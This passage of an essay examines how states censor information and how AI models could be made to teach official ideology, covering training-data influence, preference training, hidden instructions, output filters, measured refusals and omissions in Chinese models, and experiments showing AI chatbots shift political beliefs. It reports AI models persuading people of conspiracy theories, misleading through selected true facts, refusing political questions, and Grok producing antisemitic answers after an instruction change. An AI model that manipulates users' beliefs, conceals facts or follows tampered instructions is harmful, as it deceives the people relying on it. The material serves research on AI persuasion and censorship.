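The same channels had a different effect a few months later. In the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans fled to the West, many through Hungary. State media said little at first, then blamed Western trickery. In September the ruling party's newspaper ran a story about a dining-car cook who claimed that someone in Budapest had drugged him with a menthol cigarette and taken him to Vienna.

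In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) combined 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys in 1989 with a daily record of West German news reports. They compared viewers who could receive West German news with viewers who could not, in weeks when it differed more or less from the state news. People who could check the official news strongly disapproved of the censorship. In the published paper, Gläßel and Paula (2020) conclude that coverage of the emigration crisis fuelled public outrage in the weeks before the revolution.

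A low rating for the evening news does not necessarily show disaffection, since a loyal citizen can be embarrassed by a clumsy lie. But the finding helps explain why Western television could calm people in 1988 and anger them in 1989. An East German watching a Western game show had no reason to think about the government. When the news was about people leaving, she might have an empty desk beside her at work and could tell from it which broadcaster was telling the truth.

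Gläßel and Paula suggest that this risk is why modern censors tend to be selective. Some Chinese students in the Beijing experiment reacted similarly on a small scale. When they noticed in April 2016 that the government had blocked The Economist, they spent more time reading it.

### North Korea's smuggled dramas

North Korea comes closer than any other country to cutting off access to outside information completely. Ordinary people have no connection to the global internet, and radios and televisions receive only state channels unless someone tampers with them. Foreign films and South Korean dramas still get in, mostly on USB drives that smugglers carry over the Chinese border.

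Traders could readily sell dramas on those drives in the private markets, known as *jangmadang*, that grew out of the famine of the 1990s. When the state's food rations collapsed, families survived by trading there. People born since then have been taught at school that the leader provides for everyone, while much of their food came from their mothers' market stalls. They could notice that contrast without seeing anything foreign.

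Fiction may be persuasive partly because nobody seems to be trying to persuade the viewer. Gyuri Kang, who escaped North Korea by boat in 2023, found South Korean dramas "more credible than North Korea state propaganda", according to The Straits Times' *‘Currently impossible’: North Korea defections in free fall*. If a character complains about her small flat while the lights stay on all night, viewers can infer that even South Koreans who are unhappy with their housing have reliable electricity.

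Kim Jong Un's government has responded with laws aimed largely at the young. A December 2020 law against "reactionary thought and culture" punishes watching or possessing South Korean dramas, films or music with five to 15 years of forced labour. The September 2021 Youth Education Guarantee Law makes schools, parents and the youth league responsible for keeping young people away from foreign ways of speaking, dressing and behaving. These laws are good evidence that the leadership is worried, but they do not show how many young people have stopped believing in the regime's ideology.

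The penalties include death as well as prison. For a September 2025 report, the UN human rights office interviewed 314 people who had left the country. It concluded that the law allows the death penalty more widely than a decade earlier and that the authorities use it more, according to UN Geneva's *DPR Korea* (2025). James Heenan, who heads the office's work in Seoul, said that the capital crime was distributing foreign media at a certain level, not only watching it, in UNOG Newsroom's *DPRK UN Human Rights report finds 10 years of increased suffering*. An earlier UN report, based on accounts from 175 escapees, describes a task force known as "109 Sangmu" that hunts for illegal videos (The Korea Times, 2025).

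The Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organization in Seoul, counted 153 people sentenced to death in North Korea between January 2020, when the border closed, and December 2024, according to DW's Chinese-language report *看韓劇是死罪…北韓文化禁令升級 接觸外國影視遭處決暴增250%* (2026). Of these, 38 were condemned for offences involving foreign culture, religion or superstition, compared with seven in a period of the same length before the closure. The count includes only cases that reached the researchers. Far fewer refugees were getting out after 2020, so better reporting is unlikely to explain the rise.

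Young people evidently know that others are watching too. Amnesty International interviewed 25 refugees in 2025, and *North Korean defectors report executions for consuming South Korean media* (Kim, 2026) quotes their view that "everyone knows everyone watches". Kuran's thresholds imply that this should be dangerous for the regime, yet no uprising has followed. Someone who knows that a neighbour likes South Korean dramas may still not know whether he wants the Kims gone, or what he would risk. The state also makes sure that people know about its executions. Several interviewees said that the authorities had ordered them to attend executions, in some cases while they were still at school.

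Antena 3's *Coreea de Nord a executat copii de liceu pentru că s-au uitat*, a Romanian report on Amnesty's interviews, notes that the last of the 25 interviewees left North Korea in June 2020, six months before the new law. They can describe how officials punished viewers before the law, including the bribes that let richer families escape with a warning, but not first-hand whether it has worked.

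### What refugees can and cannot show

Surveys of refugees suggest that many North Koreans lost faith in the regime before they left. South Korea's unification ministry published results from 6,351 refugees in 2024. Among those who had escaped between 2016 and 2020, more than four fifths had watched foreign videos while living in North Korea, and more than half had disapproved of hereditary rule by the Kim family.

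Both figures probably overstate what is normal in North Korea. Most refugees are women from the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled goods are easiest to find, and nearly all of them, like the Soviet emigrants, chose to leave. They also answer in South Korea, whose government supports them. Sullivan (2025) reports that escapees interviewed by the UN expressed "a clear and strong desire for change", but they too had chosen to leave. Such surveys also cannot show that dramas caused the disaffection. Kern and Hainmueller make this objection to Cold War surveys of people from eastern Europe, because those who listened to Western radio probably already differed from those who didn't.

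Greg Scarlatoiu, who runs the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea in Washington, told DW that the number of true believers is falling rapidly and that violence is replacing indoctrination. He also said the children of the urban elite are hooked on smuggled films. If he is right about the elite, North Korea has the same weakness as China, since the young people who stand to inherit the system have the best access to competing ideas. But he campaigns against the regime and cannot survey belief inside the country.

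Evidence from refugees is also becoming scarcer. More than 2,900 North Koreans reached South Korea in 2009, but only 63 did in the first half of 2026. Fences, cameras and strips of sand that preserve footprints now line the border with China. For years, refugee surveys will include almost no one who started school after the 2021 law, though this is the group that would show whether keeping out more outside information produces belief, ignorance or just better concealment.

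### One approved assistant in place of search

The students in Beijing used browsers, but a growing number of young people now ask a conversational AI system instead. China's official internet registry counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier, and about four fifths of users used it to answer questions. Those figures do not separate political questions from those about homework or recipes. The Reuters Institute's survey of 48 news markets that year, which left out mainland China, found that 7 percent of people, and 15 percent of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week.

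Suppose a government allows only assistants that follow its line, and a student asks one about a protest her uncle mentioned. A censored search engine would have given her a list of pages, and she might have noticed oddly few results, a dead link, or two accounts that disagreed. The assistant gives her one fluent paragraph, and she cannot see what it has left out. A plausible answer is more likely to end her search than a refusal, which would at least show her that the subject was sensitive and might make her more curious, as the block on The Economist did.

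She also loses the chance to find things she wasn't looking for. The encouraged students in Beijing started spending more time on Wikipedia, and Chen and Yang think that reports of current events prompted them to look up censored events from the past. They also note that uninformed students "do not know what and when to ask". This limits an assistant more than a newspaper, because a newspaper's front page shows readers stories they didn't ask for. A student who has never heard of the Panama Papers will not ask an assistant about them, even if it would answer honestly.

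An assistant can also earn trust by teaching chemistry well, and that trust can carry over into history, as it can with a teacher. State broadcasters that misreported the harvest lacked this advantage. But the same trust could make a lie more damaging. East Germans turned against state news when they could check it, and a student who catches a lie about something she saw may start to question everything else the assistant has told her. The safest approved assistant for a regime would therefore be accurate about whatever students can check.

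Finally, an assistant answers each student in private. East Germans who had watched the same broadcast could discuss it at work the next day. Two students who ask an assistant about the same protest may get different answers, and neither knows what the other asked, so even if both notice something wrong, they have no shared experience to discuss.

All of this depends on young people having access only to the approved assistant. In China, the software that opens foreign news sites can also open foreign assistants, and students have more everyday reasons to want one than they had to want the New York Times. A student who gets a foreign assistant for help with her code could also ask it about the protest, so the low demand for foreign news that has protected Chinese censorship might protect it less. In North Korea, the USB drives that carry the dramas could also carry a model small enough to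 run offline on a phone.

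## How a state makes an AI model teach its ideology

A government that allows only approved assistants still has to make them teach its ideology. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Developers then train the model to answer questions, and whoever operates it adds instructions and checks. A state can intervene at any of these stages. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) rates control of the training text as the most fundamental and most expensive method, and controls added at the end as the cheapest and most superficial.

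### Training text

A model learns most of what it knows from its training text. Chinese AI companies filter out material that conflicts with "core socialist values", and the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for them to train on.

A state can also influence models it doesn't control, because developers everywhere train on text from the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had either scripted or distributed through a Party study app. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used for training, for long matching passages. About 1.6 percent of its Chinese documents matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political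 institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording had spread to other sites.

To see whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

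Outsiders can't retrain commercial models in this way, so Waight and colleagues put the same questions to them in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who weren't told which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. When an AI model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o's answers and 88 percent for Claude Opus's. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, those with less free media also tended to get more pro-government answers in the local language. That pattern is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their models trained on. Waight and colleagues also found the language gap in newer models they tested shortly before publication.

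Foreign developers can resist this influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training text for a model of European languages. It argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so Russian web pages on some subjects present only the state-approved position.

### Approved answers and ratings

Developers can next train a model on example questions with approved answers. For a forbidden subject, the approved answer may be a refusal. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This training works best on questions that resemble the examples. If a pupil asks about the subject in an unexpected way, the model may draw on its original training text instead.

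In *从“通用”到“垂直”* (From "general" to "vertical"), Zhang Guoqi and Duan Ganghui of the School of Marxism at South China University of Technology recommend making models for political education by adding doctrinal knowledge to an existing general model, because this takes less computing power than building one from scratch. But the general model has already learned from text the state did not choose.

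Training on ratings reaches more questions than examples do. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to build a reward model that gives every answer a score, *r*. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, raters should prefer it 88 percent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model to maximize

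$$\text{average } r - \beta D$$

where *D* measures how far its answers have moved from those it gave before this training, and β sets the penalty for moving. A state that chooses the raters largely determines *r*. With a low β, the raters' preferences override more of what the model had learned, but the model may drift into repeating whatever phrases score well. Raters who reward slogans will get slogans, and the tutor's lessons may come to resemble the Komsomol reports that secretaries put together from old speeches.

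Developers can also replace most of the raters with a written list of principles and a second model that grades answers against it. Anthropic and OpenAI use versions of this method for safety. Writing a new list is easier than collecting thousands of new ratings, so the method would suit a government that often revises its doctrine. But the results depend on how the grading model interprets the list.

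### Libraries, instructions and filters

The remaining controls leave the model unchanged. Tutoring software can search a library of vetted documents before each answer and give the model the passages it finds. Officials can then update a lesson by replacing a document. But the search may return the wrong passage, or two speeches from different years that contradict each other. If the library has nothing on a subject, the model answers from its training.

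Operators also give a model standing instructions that accompany every conversation and are normally hidden from users. These instructions cost almost nothing and take effect immediately, but even short ones can have unintended consequences. When Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its model Grok to be more "politically incorrect", Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

Output filters are separate programs that check a model's answer and block it if it breaks a rule. They can act too late, after a pupil has seen that another answer exists. Financial Times journalists watched Yi-Large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

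### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one.

| Model | Year tested | Refused (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
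|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32 | between 8 and 22 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama 2, Llama 2 Uncensored, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2025) | – | 0–3 | 6–10 |

Some of the inaccurate answers were invented. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Other answers omitted important facts, which suits a regime better than a refusal or an absurd invention. For example, one answer to a question about internet censorship discussed managing the internet in accordance with the law but didn't mention the Great Firewall.

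Regulation is a likely cause of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved it. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general technical weakness cannot explain all of it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training text plays some part, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins may explain its low refusal rate just as well.

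*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek was more biased towards Beijing's position when asked about Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese. Training text alone would not predict this result either. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have tuned the model for foreign audiences, but calls this speculative.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers a refusal by giving ten models the same political request and changing only the setting, to China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused considerably more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with collective action than with expressing an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. The comparison within each model is more informative than overall refusal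 rates, which depended heavily on the models included.

These guardrails discourage even rallies that support the regime, so a model that has them would be poorly suited to organizing young people. Most of the measurements concern what models leave out, and omissions can keep pupils ignorant without making them believe the regime's ideology.

### Are safety researchers building tools for censors?

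Alignment is the field of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods work equally well for whoever chooses those values. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. Governments can force companies to use training this way. A company that wants access to the Chinese market might apply China's rules to all its users, because maintaining a separate version for each country is expensive.

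Ball and Hackemann want independent audits, better tests for censorship and more competition between models. They don't want alignment research to stop, because poorly aligned models can also do serious harm.

Governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. But a ban only removes a competitor and does not produce a tutor that teaches the official account.

A stronger reply is that censors would have obtained most of these methods anyway. A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so companies had a commercial reason to develop training on ratings, even without safety concerns. Keyword filters are much older than language models. If so, abandoning alignment research would make AI more dangerous without taking much away from censors. This reply answers the accusation in the paper's title better than it answers the practical warning, because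 a state can still use each improvement. The proposed remedies are also weakest when the state itself is the malicious actor, which is where the danger is greatest, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that nobody has worked out what to do in that case.

### Why doctrine is hard to teach reliably

Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in their sources, which researchers call hallucinations. Yang's *The Generation and Elimination of Hallucinations in AI-enabled Ideological and Political Education* (2025; available in an unofficial English translation) examines the problem from the Party's perspective. Yang, who works at a school of Marxism in China, worries about errors that would concern any teacher, such as wrong dates and wrongly named historical figures. But political education also has fixed formulas, and even a slight change in wording counts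 as an error. Yang gives the example of a model that calls the "Socialist Core Values" the "Value System of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

Yang also counts answers that put the individual above the collective as hallucinations. Most AI researchers would not, since such an answer may accurately reflect the training text. Yang is describing disagreement with the Party, which better fact-checking would not remove. The article gives examples of these failures but does not measure how often they happen.

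Yang's remedies include filtered data, an official library, expert review of sensitive answers and a "Red Emergency Stop Button" to block bad ones. One of the main attractions of an AI tutor is that the state needs fewer trusted people, but expert review would again require many of them.

Some contradictions are in the doctrine itself. The Party's 1981 resolution condemned the Cultural Revolution but ranked Mao's achievements above his mistakes. A teacher can avoid discussing how both can be true by moving on to the next topic, but an AI tutor that answers questions all evening will have to deal with the follow-up. Yang complains that models treat such problems as a choice between two sides and miss the dialectical unity that Marxists see in them. A model trained to defend both sides might favour whichever one the pupil's question suggests.

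When a state changes its political line, it has to update its AI models quickly. Yang proposes compulsory updates every quarter. On that schedule, an AI tutor in 1971 could have kept praising Lin Biao for weeks after his fall. New instructions could have stopped the praise within hours, but the model would still have been trained on years of text that called him a hero, and pupils would have remembered what they were taught the day before.

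A regime might try to avoid all this by training a model only on approved text. Such a model would know less science, history and foreign news, giving the regime a technical version of Caplan's dilemma. The model would also be bad at censorship. A model that has never encountered the 1989 protests can't recognize a carefully worded question about them, and it has no prepared answer when a pupil repeats what her uncle saw. Research cited by Waight and colleagues suggests that it is also hard to remove the influence of particular text after training without making the model worse.

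### An AI system in place of a teacher

The Russian school that keeps the approved history textbook in its basement could not put away an AI tutor that runs on every pupil's tablet. The tutor also has no private doubts to reveal through its expression or tone, as a teacher might. The ministry could change a lesson in every school overnight without retraining teachers.

In practice the lessons would be less uniform than this suggests, because a model's answers vary with the language and wording of a question. But a bad update could mislead an entire cohort, whereas a teacher who muddles the doctrine misleads only thirty pupils. A model can also repeat dissidents' doubts if its training text includes their memoirs. Sincere teachers can also help a regime. If Rantala is right about Pirkkala, the children there learned more from adults they admired than from the handout.

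Replacing teachers with AI would also make a state depend more on the loyalty of a much smaller group, the engineers who can change the model. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ball and Hackemann describe this as deliberate promotion of Musk's political agenda, while xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. If xAI's account is right, someone changed what Grok told users around the world without permission. An engineer who doubted the state's ideology and had similar access to a national AI tutor could change what it taught in every classroom, far more than a teacher with the same doubts could reach.

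## How strongly AI conversation changes political beliefs

A government that gets a model to follow its line still needs pupils to believe what the model tells them. Experiments with tens of thousands of adults show that a short conversation with an AI model can shift political opinions considerably. Giving the model information about the person seems to add little, although fears about AI indoctrination often assume that an AI tutor would be far more persuasive because it can fit its argument to each pupil, which textbooks and broadcasts could not do.

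### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each person at random either to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is

$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

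where $\bar{y}$ is a group's average rating after the conversation. If the averages are 62 and 52, the effect is 10 percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but the conversation, and the control group shows how much people would have changed anyway. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later. If the gap is then 4 points, 40 percent of the effect has survived.

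An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether talking with an AI could change beliefs that people rarely give up. In the study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories explained what they believed and why, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo replied to each person's evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

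Later experiments support the result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found the same effect when people thought the AI was human (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025). Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, a separate Dutch and German team, found that chatbots also reduced conspiracy beliefs about health (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026).

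These models argued for true claims, but a state tutor often would not. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place did about as well in both directions. Participants' trust in AI rose more after the model argued for the theory than after it argued against it.

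The model then corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell below its starting level. That is encouraging for open societies, but a state would not supply the correction. Because the researchers corrected everyone straight away, the experiment also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote.

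The table shows how much several changes added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
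| Personalization | 0.43 |

The reward model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A state with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive tutor if it could collect enough conversations to train on.

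With most of the successful changes, the models made more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Models that appealed to people's moral values did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. If this carries over to political education, a tutor would be more persuasive citing growth figures and hospital openings than reciting slogans.

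### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. The table gives each group's effect on political attitudes.

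| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models were more persuasive than the debaters largely because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. A human teacher might therefore be as persuasive as an AI tutor that has to speak aloud at an ordinary pace. She also has the advantage of being familiar to her students, which the experiment didn't test because its persuaders were all strangers to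 the people they talked to.

The last experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

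An AI that changes people's opinions may not change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models got people to sign real petitions and donate to charity, but their effects on attitudes and on behaviour showed no correlation. The strategy that changed attitudes most produced less action than any of eight strategies designed to prompt it. An AI tutor might therefore convince a pupil that the youth league does good work without getting the pupil to attend.

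### How long the effects last

Conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 British study kept 36 to 42 percent of their effect after a month. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. They found that the conversations had larger effects than video advertisements usually do, and that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

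The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations.

If the effect faded at a constant rate and 40 percent of it remained after one month, almost none would remain after ten. The 14 percent that did remain suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

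### How much does personalization add?

Several studies have found that personalizing political messages adds little or nothing to their persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages, some of them tailored to the reader's demographic details. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the others. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for customized messages over a generic one.

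The 2025 British study tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to each person. The simplest gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. The others trained the model, or the reward model that chose its replies, on this information and nine other facts, such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average effect, and no method ever added more than 1 point.

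*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect. In the study, 900 Americans debated a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents had information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

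That figure combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher than a human's, although that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives 1.48, so the personal data raised the odds by roughly half. That increase is only just statistically significant (p = .04), and human opponents did no better with the same data.

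Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that political advertisements matched to readers' personalities were more effective than unmatched ones. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that warning people about the targeting did not remove this advantage.

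One explanation for the conflicting results is that experiments used different kinds of data for personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that these range from demographics to people's stated preferences, and reports the view that richer information, such as personality traits or moral values, is needed. For example, it is hard to predict which argument about railway ownership will persuade a man if all you know is that he is 45 and has a degree. Hackenburg and Margetts accept that demographic data may understate what personalization can do, so their own result may be a lower bound.

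But the kind of data can't fully explain the difference. Salvi's experiment used only basic demographics and found a substantial effect, while the British study gave models people's own reasons and found a tiny one. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since Salvi's experiment was far smaller.

How much the models could write may also affect how much personalization helps. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its argument well. Its style did not change when it had personal data, and the researchers suspect it raised different issues instead. In the British study, a model could make dozens of claims, and one of them might matter to the person even if the model knew nothing about them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, personalization matters most when a tutor has to be brief.

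People also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. If a pupil says she doubts the official history because her grandfather was in a labour camp, that gives the tutor more to use in persuading her than a file on her age and district would. Every chatbot can adapt to what its user has just said, so the experiments on personalization measure only the effect of adding information from outside the conversation. The conspiracy dialogues depended heavily on replies to each believer's evidence, but they were not compared with a standard rebuttal.

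The largest gap in the evidence is on longer contact, because a ten-minute session gives a model little chance to use information about the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's model kept summaries of earlier conversations, another's had the results of a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about them. Repeated contact did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close to them people felt the AI was, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

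The effects of five days of advice about friends and partners are a poor guide to the effects of ten years of political education. A tutor that had taught a girl since she was six would know which examples she remembers and whom she admires. That knowledge could well add more than half a point to its effect on her beliefs, but the experiments so far give no basis for estimating how much more.

### Persuasiveness against accuracy

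Changes that made the models in the British study more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

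A state's AI tutor that presses pupils hard makes errors they may later discover, since a tutor that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes gives them a lot to check.

A state could instead tell the tutor to mislead with true statements. In one experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims. It became about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. When it did promote them successfully, it did so largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. This method is less persuasive than lying but harder to detect, and writers of official histories have long used it.

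Telling a model to be truthful doesn't guarantee that it will be balanced. A commentary on the election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warns that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" because of imbalances in the information they contain. A model trained on a state's own articles would have such imbalances by design.

### Repeated conversations and biased writing help

Nearly all these results measure the effect of a single conversation. Most of the effect fades within months, so a regime would have to rely on repeated conversations. Whether repetition sustains or adds to the effect is not yet known. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) concludes that lasting change may require repeated exposure rather than a one-off conversation.

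A simple calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose each conversation adds *p* points and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Just after each conversation, the total then settles at

$$\frac{p}{1 - r}$$

If each conversation shifts a pupil's views by 10 points and 40 percent of that shift remains after a month, the total shift from monthly conversations would level off at about 17 points. If the loss is steady over four weeks, about 80 percent remains after each week, and weekly conversations would level off at about 49 points. Real conversations would add less and less, because a pupil who has heard the arguments and already agrees has less left to change. Even so, how often a tutor talks to a pupil could matter far more than personalization, which adds a fraction of a point.

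A tutor can also influence pupils without arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Pupils write essays every week, and one who accepts a suggested sentence about the Party's achievements may feel the thought was her own. The experiment did not test whether the change lasted.

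AI writing help can also change how much agreement people see around them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, and found that the results leaned in particular directions. If the same assistant edits every pupil's posts, a pupil who doubts the regime's ideology may read her classmates' posts and conclude that no one shares her doubts.

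### From a paid session to a controlled childhood

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid adults who had agreed to take part. They talked for a few minutes about issues such as transport or tax, and could look up opposing arguments the same evening. Several of these conditions probably made the effect smaller than it would be for a child whose information is controlled by a regime. Researchers doubt that many adults would choose to sit through a dense political discussion with a chatbot, but a pupil can't decline one. The pupil also doesn't hear a rival candidate's case or any correction.

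A child also knows less than an adult, and in the comparison with human persuaders, the models' advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, and a child may trust an AI tutor that helps her every day, especially if she becomes attached to it. However, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. A generation that grows up with these systems might therefore be more trusting or more jaded, and we cannot tell which from the findings on adults.

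Other differences would weaken the effect. Most participants had no particular reason to suspect that the model served a government, whereas a pupil who knows that the ministry runs her tutor has good reason to think it biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it politically biased, even though it was only correcting misconceptions about economics. Strong opponents may also become more firmly opposed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found signs of this among people with extreme views, but the finding is tentative because the study had only 336 participants.

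Many participants were not persuaded at all. In the comparison with human persuaders, 48 percent of those who initially opposed the statement supported it after talking to a model. Even for the most effective persuaders anyone had tested, that is far from the near-unanimity the strong claim requires, although a pupil would have many more conversations than these participants did.

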